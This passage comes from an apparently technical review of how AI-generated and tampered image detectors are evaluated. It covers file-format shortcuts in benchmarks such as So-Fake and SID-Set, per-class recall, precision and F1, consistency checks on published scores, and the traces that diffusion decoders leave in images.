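A rule that labels every JPEG real and every PNG fake would correctly classify 66.7% of the real images, 89.8% of the synthetic ones and all of the tampered ones. With real and fake images weighted equally, its accuracy would be 80.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

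Telling all three classes apart is harder because both fake classes are mostly PNGs. The table shows the percentage of each class that each of three simple rules would classify correctly. The last column shows the average across classes, called balanced accuracy.

| Rule | Real | Synthetic | Tampered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at random | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| JPEG is real, PNG is synthetic | 66.7 | 89.8 | 0 | 52.2 |
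| JPEG is real, PNG is tampered | 66.7 | 0 | 100 | 55.6 |

Classifying images by file format alone scores about 22 points higher than guessing. Image size can then help separate the two kinds of PNG, tampered and synthetic. Among the tampered training images, the minimum and median long side are both 512 pixels, so at least half of these images have a long side of exactly 512 pixels. The median for synthetic images is 768 pixels.

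Suppose a rule uses only file format and image size, labelling JPEGs real, PNGs of exactly 512 pixels tampered, and all other PNGs synthetic. It would correctly label 66.7% of the real images, at least 50% of the tampered ones and at least 39.8% of the synthetic ones. Its average accuracy across the three classes would be at least 52.2%, and probably higher.

In So-Fake's validation set, 67.8% of real images, 9.0% of synthetic images and no tampered images are JPEGs, so the format-based rules would work about as well as in training, and validation wouldn't expose the problem. The best detectors do far better than these rules, and several exceed 90% on these images, but part of their scores could still come from the format.

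Detectors normally receive an image's pixels but not its file name. The pixels still hold much of the clue to the image's format in JPEG's block grid, though the grid may be less reliable than the file name. If an editor splices an object into a JPEG photograph and saves the result as a PNG, the untouched area can keep the original JPEG's grid.

### Do detectors take the shortcut?

*Fake or JPEG?* (2024) describes experiments with detectors trained on GenImage, a large real-or-generated benchmark in which the real images are JPEGs and the generated ones are uncompressed. When the researchers compressed the generated images, the detectors labeled many of them natural, even at the high JPEG quality setting of 95. This result doesn't prove that the detectors relied on the difference in format, since compression might have destroyed traces left by the generator.

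The second experiment tested that explanation with real photographs of faces, which have no generator traces to destroy. The more the researchers compressed the photographs, the more often the detectors correctly labelled them natural, so the detectors were treating compression as a sign of authenticity.

The same mismatch can distort results for detectors not trained on real and fake images. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026), heavy JPEG compression seemed to improve one detector's performance on GenImage. The real images were already JPEG-compressed, so another round initially changed them less than it changed the PNG fakes. Correcting for this changed the effect of compression but not the ranking of the generators, so results on robustness to compression are especially vulnerable to the mismatch. Compression still made images from BigGAN, an older generator,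 easier to detect after the correction, so the mismatch did not explain every odd result.

Even when every class uses the same file format, the compression settings can differ between classes. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) examines a collection in which both the real and the generated faces are JPEGs. A JPEG file contains a quantisation table, which sets how coarsely the compression rounds off detail. In the images the researchers checked, all the real files shared one table and all the generated files shared another, so a program could separate the classes perfectly without decoding any images.

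The study's detectors did badly on a second collection, made up of screenshots, which have lost these differences in compression. The researchers couldn't tell whether the poor results came from the missing compression clue or from the detectors' failure to adapt to a new kind of image.

### One encoding path for every class

The obvious remedy is to save every image in the same way, but its success depends on how this is done. Kuturin and colleagues trained detectors on 169,751 photographs from online product reviews and 16,776 generated images. The photographs were in WebP, a compressed format common on websites, and the generated images were JPEGs.

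Their measure was PR-AUC, which summarises how well a detector ranks fakes above real images. A perfect detector scores 1, and random ranking scores about 0.09 on their test set. Their strongest model scored 0.9999, but this fell to 0.7254 when they converted the generated test images to WebP. The scores of five public detectors changed by at most 0.07 on the same test, which suggests that the conversion hadn't simply destroyed the evidence. However, those detectors were already weak on these images, so their scores had less room to fall.

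The team then retrained the model with the generated images converted to WebP. It scored 0.9976 on test images converted the same way, but detected only 24.7% of the fakes when the generated files were in their original format. Only the generated images had been through the team's converter, so the model had learned to recognise the converter instead of the format. A benchmark builder who converts one class to match another could make the same mistake.

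Giving both classes the same final resizing and WebP compression worked much better. It raised the average score on files in their original formats from 0.680 to 0.892 for models that combined a general vision network with hand-designed forensic measurements. Models trained this way can't learn to separate the classes by how the files were last saved, because that step is identical for every training image.

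Traces of earlier processing can survive re-encoding. A detector using only the 44 hand-designed measurements scored 0.7145 on the re-encoded images, where chance was 0.254. Kuturin and colleagues attribute this to remaining signs of compression, although the measurements could also have picked up traces of generation. The final model relied very little on these measurements, but its label for a third of the test images still switched between "real" and "fake" under at least one of eight compression histories.

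### What So-Fake's normalization test rules out

In So-Fake-OOD, the real images are mostly JPEGs and the fakes mostly PNGs. To normalize the formats, Huang and colleagues resized every image so that its long side was 1,024 pixels, then saved it as a JPEG at quality 85. They ran five trained detectors on the new copies without retraining them.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, original files (%) | After normalization (%) | Drop (points) |
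|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 48.6 | 44.1 | 4.5 |
| EFFORT | 65.5 | 62.2 | 3.3 |
| SIDA | 65.6 | 62.4 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.3 | 61.8 | 3.5 |
| So-Fake-R1 | 72.0 | 70.3 | 1.7 |

The ranking stayed the same and So-Fake-R1 lost only 1.7 points. This is good evidence that the original file formats and sizes explain little of its overall score on So-Fake-OOD. A detector that mainly treated JPEGs as real would have labelled nearly every normalized image real and fallen to about 33%. The evidence is weaker for UnivFD, which started only 15.3 points above chance and lost nearly a third of that margin.

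Huang and colleagues go further and say that normalization removes all format information linked to the classes, but the results from Kuturin and colleagues give reason to doubt this. After normalization, a social media photograph has usually been JPEG-compressed at least twice, while a fake that started as a PNG may have been JPEG-compressed only once. Resizing can also leave a difference. The median long side of the real test images was 1,407 pixels, so at least half of them were shrunk, whereas the median fake was already 1,024 pixels long and needed no resizing.

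Balanced accuracy could also hide changes that partly cancel out. If accuracy rose by 3 points on real images and fell by 4 on each kind of fake, the average would drop by only 1.7 points. A detector that partly relied on file format would shift this way, because every image is now a JPEG. Scores for each class would show whether this happened, but Huang and colleagues report only the average.

The test also normalized only So-Fake-OOD, so it does not show how much the format contributes to scores on So-Fake's validation images. A detector could use the format on familiar images and rely on other evidence elsewhere. Researchers could check this by normalizing the validation images too, or by retraining the detectors on images all processed the same way.

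The team also compared the frequency content of the three classes, or how much of each image is fine detail and how much is broad shapes. The classes overlapped heavily, though real images had slightly more fine detail, so a simple rule based on overall sharpness is unlikely to work. But the team shrank every image to 256 × 256 pixels before comparing the full frequency patterns, which would have removed much of the fine detail where traces of processing tend to be.

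### Controls for content and source

With So-Fake's method, one photograph can supply images for all three classes: the photograph itself, a synthetic image based on its caption and a tampered copy. If these were divided between the training and validation sets, a detector could benefit from having already seen the scene. Huang and colleagues prevent this by keeping all images from the same source photograph in the same set.

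Grouping images this way does not remove systematic differences between classes. Kuturin and colleagues also kept each product's images on one side of their split, but their first model still reached 0.9999, largely by recognising the file format.

Huang and colleagues also looked for photographs that appear in both So-Fake-Set and So-Fake-OOD. They compared a random 10% of the real images from each and found 19 very similar pairs, none of which were duplicates. But these samples cover only 1% of the possible pairs. If the sets shared about 300 photographs, or roughly 1% of So-Fake-OOD's real images, the check would still have had a 5% chance of finding none of them. A larger overlap is therefore unlikely, but the check can't rule out a smaller one.

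A detector could also use the source platform as a shortcut in So-Fake-OOD. The team made no fakes from X or Instagram pictures because those platforms restrict redistribution, so every image from them is real. These images make up about 10,000 of the 33,500 real photographs. When Huang and colleagues left them out, So-Fake-R1's balanced accuracy was 71.9%, compared with 72.0% on the full set. The link between platform and label therefore contributes almost nothing to the model's overall score.

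Matched pairs offer tighter control over content. Mareen and colleagues built TGIF2 from COCO photographs at least 512 pixels on each side, with no more than 50 from any object category, and had several models edit the same photographs. Some edits have both a spliced and a fully regenerated version. The two versions share the same scene, camera and mask, so none of these can explain why a detector responds differently to them.

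The two images in a matched pair may still have been saved differently, so matching works best when both go through the same encoding steps. Matching also can't remove a pattern that all the pairs share. For example, if every edit falls on an object, a detector may learn to look for objects, so Mareen and colleagues added edits with randomly placed masks.

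## Per-class accuracy, precision and recall

Researchers usually condense a detector's answers on the three classes of test images into one or two scores. A detector that misses most tampered images can still get a good score.

### From a table of answers to a score

A confusion matrix is a table of true classes against predicted classes. Suppose a detector sees 1,000 images of each class and answers as follows:

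| True class | Labelled real | Labelled synthetic | Labelled tampered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 900 | 40 | 60 | 1,000 |
| Synthetic | 20 | 960 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Tampered | 500 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,420 | 1,100 | 480 | 3,000 |

In the confusion matrix, correct answers are on the diagonal, and each cell off the diagonal shows the count of one kind of mistake. This detector classifies real and synthetic images well but labels half of the tampered photographs as real.

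Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, derives the usual scores from such counts. Let $m_{ij}$ be the number of images of class $i$ that the detector gave label $j$. The recall $R_i$ and precision $P_i$ of class $i$ are:

$$R_i = \frac{m_{ii}}{\sum_j m_{ij}}, \qquad P_i = \frac{m_{ii}}{\sum_j m_{ji}}$$

Recall is the share of a class's images that receive the right label. The detector found 400 of the 1,000 tampered images, so its tampered recall is 40%. Precision is the share of images given a label that belong to that class. Of the 480 images the detector labelled tampered, 400 were tampered, so its tampered precision is 83.3%. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) describes precision as how far we can trust the model when it predicts a class. By that standard, this detector's "tampered" label is fairly trustworthy, but its "real" label isn't, because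 500 of the 1,420 images that received it were tampered.

F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, which stays closer to the lower of them than an ordinary average would:

$$F_i = \frac{2 P_i R_i}{P_i + R_i}$$

The F1 score for a class equals twice the number of its images labelled correctly, divided by the sum of the number of images in the class and the number given its label. For the tampered class, that is (2 × 400) / (1,000 + 480), or 54.1%.

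| Class | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 90.0 | 63.4 | 74.4 |
| Synthetic | 96.0 | 87.3 | 91.4 |
| Tampered | 40.0 | 83.3 | 54.1 |
| Average | 75.3 | 78.0 | 73.3 |

Balanced accuracy is the average in the recall column, 75.3%. Opitz calls it macro recall and interprets it as the chance that the detector is right about a random image from a randomly chosen class.

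Two formulas share the name "macro F1". One averages the F1 scores of the classes, which gives 73.3% here. The other takes the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall, which gives 76.6%. Opitz cites a proof that the two can differ by as much as 50 points, so a paper that reports macro F1 should also state which formula it uses.

### Two meanings of "accuracy on tampered images"

Accuracy over a whole test set is simply the share of correct answers. For a single class, though, the word has two meanings.

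In three-class forensics, per-class accuracy usually means recall, which is 40% for tampered images in the example. It can also mean accuracy at separating one class from the rest, here tampered images from all others. The detector correctly identified 400 tampered images and did not call 1,920 of the other images tampered, so its accuracy in this sense is 2,320 out of 3,000, or 77.3%, even though the detector missed most of the tampered images.

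Per-class accuracy compares one class with all the others combined, so the two groups are unequal even when the three classes are the same size. A detector that never used the label "tampered" would still score 66.7% for that class, since two thirds of the images aren't tampered. *Towards the Improvement of Automated Scientific Document Categorization by Deep Learning* (2017) points out this problem for classifiers in general.

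Averaging one-against-the-rest accuracy over the three classes still gives an inflated score, because each mistake counts as correct for one class. If the detector calls a tampered photograph real, the answer counts as wrong for the tampered and real classes but as correct for the synthetic class, since the detector didn't call the image synthetic. In the example, the average is 83.6%, about 8 points above the balanced accuracy, and random guessing would average 55.6%.

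SID-Set's results table has an "Acc" column for each class, but the values only make sense as recall. The detector Gram-Net, for example, scores 0.8% on tampered images. If that were one-against-the-rest accuracy, Gram-Net would have labelled nearly every real and synthetic image as tampered, which its scores of 70.1% and 93.5% on those classes rule out. *ForensicsTok* (2026), which follows the same scoring protocol, describes the average of these values as class-balanced accuracy.

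### The effect of the class mix

Unlike most other scores, recall doesn't depend on how common each class is, as long as the kinds of images within each class stay the same. A detector can have high overall accuracy despite failing on tampered images if the test set contains few of them. Its precision can also be much higher on a test set with equal numbers of each class than it would be in use.

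Take the detector from the example and merge "synthetic" and "tampered" into one "fake" label, as a two-way benchmark would. It correctly calls 90% of the real images real. It calls 98% of the synthetic images fake, since either fake label now counts as right, but only 50% of the tampered ones. Now suppose the test set has as many fakes as real images, and tampered images make up 5% of the fakes. The accuracy is:

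$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,0.90 + (0.95 \times 0.98 + 0.05 \times 0.50)\,\big] = 92.8\%$$

The same detector, whose balanced accuracy was 75.3%, now appears to be right almost 93% of the time. If it had missed every tampered image instead of half of them, its accuracy would have dropped by only 1.25 points, to about 91.6%. A reader who saw only the overall accuracy could easily mistake that drop for an ordinary difference between two training runs.

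Precision changes even more when the detector is used outside the benchmark. In a hypothetical social media feed of 100,000 images, 98,000 are real, 1,000 are synthetic and 1,000 are tampered. If the detector makes each kind of mistake as often as before, it wrongly calls 6% of the real images tampered, which is 5,880 false alarms. It also calls 20 synthetic images tampered and correctly finds 400 of the tampered ones. Only 400 of its 6,300 "tampered" labels are right, so precision is about 6%.

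| Label | Precision with equal classes (%) | Precision in the feed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 63.4 | 99.4 |
| Synthetic | 87.3 | 19.3 |
| Tampered | 83.3 | 6.3 |

Balanced accuracy is 75.3% in both settings, so it does not show this. *The MCC-F1 curve* (2020) makes the same point with a two-class example in which balanced accuracy is 0.83 but precision is only 0.25. Plain accuracy is also a poor guide to performance on the feed, because the detector scores 89.6%, while labelling every image real would score 98%.

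Almost all the false alarms come from real photographs, so the most important figure for the feed is how often the detector calls a real photograph tampered. For half of its "tampered" labels to be right at the same recall, it could mislabel at most about 0.4% of real photographs this way, compared with 6% in the example. Benchmarks with equal-sized classes rarely report this rate separately. Recall on real images is close, but it doesn't separate those called tampered from those called synthetic.

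Opitz suggests rescaling the counts so that every class has the same weight before calculating precision. This makes scores comparable across test sets with different class mixes. Someone deploying a detector needs to rescale the counts to the class mix they expect instead. They can only do this if the benchmark publishes its confusion matrix or enough scores to reconstruct it.

### Scores for rankings and masks

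Recall and precision are calculated from final labels. Many detectors first produce a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which an image counts as fake. AUROC needs no threshold because it depends only on how the detector ranks fakes against real images. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

A detector can rank images perfectly and still mislabel them. If every real image scores below 0.2 and every fake scores between 0.3 and 0.4, the AUROC is 1, but a threshold of 0.5 labels every image real. This matters most on unfamiliar images, where all of a detector's scores may shift up or down together, so that an old threshold no longer separates real images from fakes.

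AUROC doesn't depend on the ratio of real to fake images, but it does depend on the mix of fakes. When a test pools two kinds of fake, the pooled AUROC is the average of their separate AUROCs, weighted by each kind's share of the fakes. A detector might have an AUROC of 0.99 on synthetic images and 0.60 on tampered ones, which is barely better than guessing. If 5% of the fakes are tampered, its pooled AUROC is still 0.97.

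The usual score for localization is intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both the predicted mask and the true mask, divided by the number in at least one of them. If an edit covers 10,000 pixels and the detector marks 10,000, of which 8,000 are right, the two masks together cover 12,000 pixels. The IoU is then 8,000 / 12,000, or 66.7%.

Plain pixel accuracy would be a poor substitute. In a 1,024 × 1,024 picture, that prediction gets only 4,000 pixels wrong, so its accuracy is 99.6%. An empty mask, which marks no pixels as tampered, would have an accuracy of 99.0%.

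Researchers also calculate F1 for masks, counting pixels instead of images. For a single mask it contains the same information as IoU, since one determines the other:

$$F = \frac{2\,\mathrm{IoU}}{1 + \mathrm{IoU}}$$

The IoU of 66.7% above therefore corresponds to an F1 of 80%. When researchers average both scores over many images, the average F1 can be lower than the value this formula gives for the average IoU, but not higher.

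That limit is a quick check on published results. For SIDA-7B, the smaller of two versions of SIDA, Huang and colleagues report an average IoU of 43.8% on SID-Set, which allows an F1 of at most 60.9%, but they report an F1 of 73.9%. PSCC-Net, an older localization network, has an IoU of 35.7%, which allows an F1 of at most 52.6%, but its reported F1 is 71.3%. The IoU and F1 columns can't describe the same tampered pixels averaged in the same way. This may be because the F1 scores also count untouched pixels, which are plentiful and easy to classify. The localization scores for So-Fake that Gallina and colleagues tabulate are all within the limit, including SIDA's IoU of 44.1% and F1 of 58.9%.

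A mask score also depends on which images it covers. In the detector by Gallina and colleagues, the part that draws masks runs only when the classifier has labelled an image tampered, but their evaluation scores masks on every tampered image, including those the classifier missed. This is a sensible way to measure localization separately from detection, but the score includes some masks that a user would never see.

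### SID-Set's results, class by class

Huang and colleagues compared SIDA with eight existing detectors on SID-Set. They ran each one with its original weights, then retrained it on SID-Set and ran it again. The retrained scores in this table are the original scores plus the published changes, and the averages are balanced accuracies calculated from the per-class scores. All figures are percentages.

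| Detector | Original: real | Synthetic | Tampered | Average | Retrained: real | Synthetic | Tampered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntifakePrompt | 64.8 | 93.8 | 30.8 | 63.1 | 88.9 | 97.5 | 90.9 | 92.4 |
| CNNSpot | 79.8 | 39.5 | 6.9 | 42.1 | 89.0 | 90.7 | 68.1 | 82.6 |
| FreDect | 83.7 | 16.8 | 11.9 | 37.5 | 46.0 | 60.9 | 37.1 | 48.0 |
| Fusing | 85.1 | 34.0 | 2.7 | 40.6 | 89.2 | 88.1 | 27.0 | 68.1 |
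| Gram-Net | 70.1 | 93.5 | 0.8 | 54.8 | 89.2 | 97.9 | 89.9 | 92.3 |
| LGrad | 64.8 | 83.5 | 6.8 | 51.7 | 62.0 | 58.0 | 99.1 | 73.0 |
| LNP | 71.2 | 91.8 | 2.9 | 55.3 | 14.4 | 36.2 | 93.3 | 48.0 |
| UnivFD | 68.0 | 62.1 | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.3 | 86.4 | 92.5 | 82.4 |

SIDA-7B, which Huang and colleagues trained on SID-Set from the start, has recalls of 89.1% on real images, 98.7% on synthetic images and 92.7% on tampered images, for a balanced accuracy of 93.5%. The larger SIDA-13B is within half a percentage point on every class. Later detectors score somewhat higher, with ForensicsTok at about 97% and the detector by Gallina and colleagues at 95.4%.

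The class scores show that Gram-Net and UnivFD have quite different problems before retraining. Gram-Net averages 54.8%, scoring very well on synthetic images but failing almost completely on tampered ones. UnivFD averages 64.7%, with mediocre scores on all three classes.

Retraining raised Gram-Net's recall on tampered images from 0.8% to 89.9%, so its original failure came more from its training images than from its design. Gram-Net and AntifakePrompt both ended only about a point behind SIDA-7B on average. SID-Set uses a different generator for each fake class, so these gains may partly come from learning to recognise the generators.

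Retrained LGrad has the highest tampered recall in the table, at 99.1%, but it found only 62.0% of the real images and 58.0% of the synthetic ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to misclassify the other classes as tampered. LNP appears to have the same problem, more severely. After retraining, it found 93.3% of the tampered images, but its real recall fell from 71.2% to 14.4%, and its average also fell. Both detectors would rank above SIDA on tampered recall alone.

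Merging the two fake classes can hide a large difference in recall between them. After retraining, Fusing's recall was 88.1% on synthetic images and 27.0% on tampered ones. Gallina and colleagues reprint the retrained scores of five of these detectors with a single "fake" column, which matches the average of the two fake classes in every case. Fusing's entry there is 57.6%, so readers can't tell from it that Fusing detects synthetic images well and tampered ones poorly. Merging also changes the overall average, because real images count for half of it instead of a third. Fusing's average rises from 68.1% to 73.4%, while UnivFD's falls from 82.4% to 78.9%.

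### A two-way detector on a three-way test

All eight older detectors were designed to classify images as real or fake. Before retraining, none could have labeled an image as tampered, so Huang and colleagues must have had some rule for scoring two-class outputs against three classes. They don't give one in their account of the experiments.

The scoring probably counted "fake" as correct for both fully synthetic and tampered images, since the original scores on tampered images are above zero. If only the exact label were accepted, every detector would score zero on tampered images, and the best possible average would be 66.7%.

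Under that lenient rule, a program that always answers "fake" scores 0% on authentic images and 100% on both fully synthetic and tampered ones, for an average of 66.7%. All eight original detectors scored lower than this. A coin flip would average 50%, well above the 33.3% expected from guessing among three labels. The lenient rule is also easier to satisfy because a detector doesn't have to distinguish synthetic images from tampered ones. The original averages therefore shouldn't be compared directly with SIDA's 93.5%.

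Seven of the eight detectors flagged tampered images as fake less often than real ones, and UnivFD was the only exception. Gram-Net's recall of 70.1% on real photographs means that it called 29.9% of them fake, yet it flagged only 0.8% of the tampered photographs. If it simply could not detect local edits, it should have flagged about the same share of both sets, assuming that they were otherwise alike.

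If the scoring rule was the lenient one, these detectors were responding to some difference between the two classes other than the edits, and that difference made the tampered images look more authentic than the authentic ones. A plausible cause is that the two classes came from different source collections. The scoring rule may also have been a different one. Either way, Gram-Net's 0.8% doesn't cleanly measure how well it detects edits.

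The retrained detectors probably had three output classes, because Huang and colleagues' explanation of LGrad's errors wouldn't make sense otherwise. If so, the detectors' averages after retraining are comparable with SIDA's in a way that their original averages aren't.

### F1 scores that repeat the recall

Huang and colleagues report an F1 score beside each recall, but for most of the original detectors the F1 score adds no information. It should add some, because F1 also depends on precision, which depends on how the detector classifies images from the other classes.

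With precision fixed at 1, the formula for F1 becomes:

$$F = \frac{2R}{1 + R}$$

Applying this formula to Gram-Net's original recalls of 70.1%, 93.5% and 0.8% gives F1 scores of 82.4%, 96.6% and 1.6%, which match the table exactly. To within rounding, the formula reproduces all 21 class scores for the seven original detectors other than UnivFD.

Scoring each class alone produces this pattern. If a program receives only tampered images and treats "tampered" as the positive answer, it can't record a false alarm, because the test contains no other images. Its precision is 1 however inaccurate the detector is, and F1 depends only on recall. Huang and colleagues don't describe scoring the classes this way, so this is an inference from the arithmetic, but 21 matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

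The effect on the scores can be large. If Gram-Net classified every image as either "real" or "fake", it classified 99.2% of the tampered images and 6.5% of the synthetic ones as real. With equal numbers of real, synthetic and tampered images, its "real" label would have a precision of 39.9%, and its F1 on real images would be 50.8%, compared with the published 82.4%.

UnivFD's F1 scores don't follow the formula, but they are too high for its recall. Precision can't exceed 1, so $2R/(1+R)$ is also the highest F1 possible for a given recall. UnivFD's original recall on synthetic images was 62.1%, which limits F1 to 76.6%, but its published F1 is 87.5%. On tampered images, the limit is 78.0% and the published F1 is 85.3%. Reading "Acc" as one-against-the-rest accuracy wouldn't make these scores possible, because the same limit applies.

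Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, developed a systematic version of this kind of check for two-class tests. Given the number of positive and negative test items, their method searches for any confusion matrix that would produce all the published scores after rounding. If none exists, either the scores or the description of the experiment must be wrong. Unlike a statistical test's result, this conclusion is certain, but it doesn't show which of the two is wrong. *mlscorecheck* (2023) describes software that runs the checks.

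The problem also occurs outside image forensics. Fazekas and Kovács applied an earlier version of the method to more than 100 papers on finding blood vessels in retinal images. They found that most of the published rankings relied on scores that were not directly comparable, because the papers had evaluated the same test images differently.

### Checking the retrained scores

If a class's F1 in a three-class table is higher than its recall, its precision is also higher than its recall, so the detector assigned that label to fewer images than the class contains. This can't be true of all three classes at once, because some images would then have no label.

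Two of the retrained detectors, FreDect and Fusing, have higher F1 scores than recalls in all three classes. FreDect's recalls are 46.0%, 60.9% and 37.1%, and its F1 scores are 47.6%, 66.0% and 53.0%. Neither detector's scores could come from a confusion matrix with one label per image, whatever the mix of classes.

When the classes are the same size, as they are in SID-Set, a more exact test is available. The number of times that a detector uses a label, divided by the number of images in that class, is $R_i/P_i$, which the definition of F1 turns into $2R_i/F_i - 1$. Over three equal classes these ratios must add up to 3, since every image gets one label. It follows that:

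$$\frac{R_1}{F_1} + \frac{R_2}{F_2} + \frac{R_3}{F_3} = 3$$

The sum is exactly 3 in the 3,000-image example and 3.00 for both SIDA-7B and SIDA-13B. Neither model's scores follow the formula with precision fixed at 1, so SIDA's F1 scores appear to be calculated properly. The retrained Gram-Net also passes.

The other seven retrained detectors fail the check by more than rounding could explain, with sums from 2.59 for FreDect to 3.12 for AntifakePrompt. Unequal class sizes in the test set could explain the smaller discrepancies, but not the results of the two detectors that break the simpler rule.

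LGrad's sum is 2.68, and its scores also conflict with the explanation for its errors. If LGrad had labelled every real and synthetic image it got wrong as "tampered", its precision on that class would be 55.3% and its F1 would be 71.0%. The published F1 for the class is 98.8%, which would mean that LGrad hardly ever called an untampered image tampered. The explanation seems more believable than the published F1, given how often errors of this kind occur in the table. The recalls are consistent with the explanation but can't prove it, because they don't show which wrong labels the images received.

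Some of the SID-Set scores in *ForensicsTok* show the same pattern. TruFor, a localization network, has a recall of 0.73 on real images, 0.99 on synthetic ones and 0.98 on tampered ones, with F1 scores of 0.84, 0.99 and 0.99. The 27% of real images it misclassified must have been labeled synthetic or tampered, which should have substantially lowered precision for at least one of those classes. If the errors were split equally between the two, both F1 scores would be about 0.93. Instead, the F1 scores for TruFor, and for PSCC-Net in the same table, match a precision of 1 in all three classes, to within rounding.

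Comparing SIDA's average F1 of 93.5% with those of the original detectors understates SIDA's lead, because SIDA's scores include a penalty for false alarms and theirs do not. The recall columns are the safer basis for comparing any two detectors in the table.

### Recovering precision from recall and F1

Where a paper has calculated F1 properly, a reader can use it to recover the precision that the paper left out. Multiplying out the definition of F1 gives $F P + F R = 2PR$. Collecting the terms that contain $P$ gives $F R = P(2R - F)$, so:

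$$P = \frac{F R}{2R - F}$$

For the tampered class in the 3,000-image example, $R = 0.400$ and $F = 0.5405$, and the formula returns the correct precision, 0.833. When the inputs are rounded, the formula can only give a range. SIDA-7B's tampered recall of 92.7% and F1 of 91.0% give a precision between 89.2% and 89.5%. ForensicsTok prints SIDA's scores to two decimal places, as 0.92 and 0.91, which would allow anything from 88.6% to 91.5%. Rounding affects the result much more when recall is low, because the denominator is then small and rounding changes it by a large proportion.

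| SIDA-7B on SID-Set | Recall (%) | F1 (%) | Recovered precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 89.1 | 91.0 | 93.0 |
| Synthetic | 98.7 | 98.6 | 98.5 |
| Tampered | 92.7 | 91.0 | 89.4 |

These numbers suggest that when SIDA got a real photograph wrong, it nearly always called it tampered. For every 1,000 images in each class, it used the label "tampered" about 1,037 times and was right 927 times, which leaves about 110 false alarms. It mislabelled only 13 of the synthetic images, so at least 97 of the false alarms must have been real photographs, out of the 109 that SIDA got wrong.

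If SIDA made the same mistakes in the feed where 98% of images are real as it did on SID-Set, it would wrongly label between 9,500 and 10,700 of every 98,000 real photographs as tampered, while detecting 927 of every 1,000 tampered ones. Only 8% or 9% of its "tampered" labels would be correct, despite its balanced accuracy of 93.5%. The same formula can be used to calculate precision on So-Fake-OOD, where Huang and colleagues also kept the three classes at about the same size.

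## What traces full generation and local editing leave

A detector can separate the three classes only by differences in their pixels, and the location of those differences matters a lot. A generator leaves traces in every part of a fully synthetic image. In a spliced edit, the traces appear only inside the mask, and the rest of the frame is still a camera photograph.

### Why a decoder marks the whole frame

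A latent diffusion model's decoder enlarges a small latent code into the full image in several steps. It applies the same learned filters at every position, so any slight regularity in how it enlarges the code repeats across the whole image.

Such repetition shows up in an image's Fourier spectrum, which measures how strongly patterns repeat at each spacing. In *When Synthetic Traces Hide Real Content*, Mandelli, Bestagini and Tubaro (2024) compared the spectra of about 1,000 photographs of faces before and after Stable Diffusion's autoencoder compressed and decoded them without editing them. They first subtracted the visible scene, leaving only fine residue. Isolated peaks appeared in the average spectrum of the decoded copies but not in that of the originals, and the researchers attribute them to the resampling steps inside the autoencoder.

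A generated image carries a trace specific to the decoder that made it. *Déjà VAE* (2026) describes looking for this trace by passing a suspect image through an autoencoder and measuring how much it changes. An image from the same decoder changes little because it already fits what that decoder can produce, while a photograph changes more. In one test with eight autoencoders, the generator's own decoder gave the strongest signal, and even a nearly identical version caught a different share of the images. Detectors of this kind mistake degraded photographs for generated images, and on a collection of images from the web, none of the autoencoders recovered the signal.

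### Why a round trip weakens camera noise

An autoencoder also removes the photograph's sensor noise. A 512 × 512 colour picture consists of 786,432 numbers, while Stable Diffusion 1.4's code for it has 16,384, or one for every 48. A code this short can describe edges, colours and broad textures because they extend over many pixels, but it is too short to record sensor noise, which is close to random from one pixel to the next.

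Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, make this argument precise. They write a photograph as $x = s + n$, where $s$ is the scene and $n$ is the noise. Suppose the autoencoder's training minimises squared error. The best possible reconstruction from a code $z$ is then the average of all the photographs that would produce that code, $\mathbb{E}[x \mid z]$. The variance of the photographs splits into two parts:

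$$\operatorname{Var}(x) = \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[x \mid z]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(x \mid z)\big]$$

The reconstruction keeps what the code records and loses the rest. If the code contains no information about the noise, all of the noise's variance is lost. In a photograph of a plain grey wall, for example, neighbouring pixels differ only because of noise. The code can record the shade of grey but not the speckle, so the decoder's best output is a smooth wall. PRNU, the sensor's fixed pattern, fades for the same reason.

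The loss extends to areas the user didn't mean to change. Nebioglu and colleagues found that 43% of the total change in pixel values in fully regenerated edits lay outside the edited region.

The derivation assumes that the code is roughly independent of the noise, which the researchers say evidence supports. Modern autoencoders are also trained to produce realistic texture, so a decoder may invent fine detail to replace what it lost, but that detail wouldn't reproduce a particular camera's noise. The measurements fit the theory fairly well. Reconstruction error was larger in photographs with more fine detail, and the correlation was about 0.94 for each of Stable Diffusion 1.4, SDXL and FLUX.1.

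### What changes at the border

*Order within Chaos* (2026) describes how each step of inpainting can leave traces. The autoencoder first smooths the photograph. The denoising network, which also trains on squared error, then tends to produce a region with less fine variation than a camera would record. Finally, the program joins the new region's code to one made from the photograph. The two codes have different statistics, so decoding them together can leave a seam.

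A fully regenerated edit can therefore also have a seam, but the same decoder produced the pixels on both sides of it. In a spliced edit, the seam separates camera pixels from decoder pixels, so the noise, compression history and fine texture can all change there at once.

| Image | Inside the edited region | Rest of the frame | Change at the border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic | No edited region | Camera traces | None |
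| Spliced edit | Generator traces | Camera traces | Strong |
| Fully regenerated edit | Generator traces | Photograph rewritten by the decoder | Weak |
| Fully synthetic | No edited region | Generator traces | None |

Localization tools detect regions that differ from the rest of the image, so they should do well on spliced edits and badly on fully regenerated ones. Synthetic image detectors give one score for the whole image and should show the opposite pattern. TGIF2 tests both predictions.

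### Two kinds of tool, opposite failures

Mareen and colleagues built TGIF2 by editing 3,124 photographs with six generators: Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL, Adobe Firefly and three versions of FLUX.1. For each chosen object, they used two masks, the object's outline and a box around it, and generated three edits with each. They also edited randomly placed rectangles. They divided the images into 19 subsets by generator, type of edit and type of mask. No object category appears in both the training and test sets.

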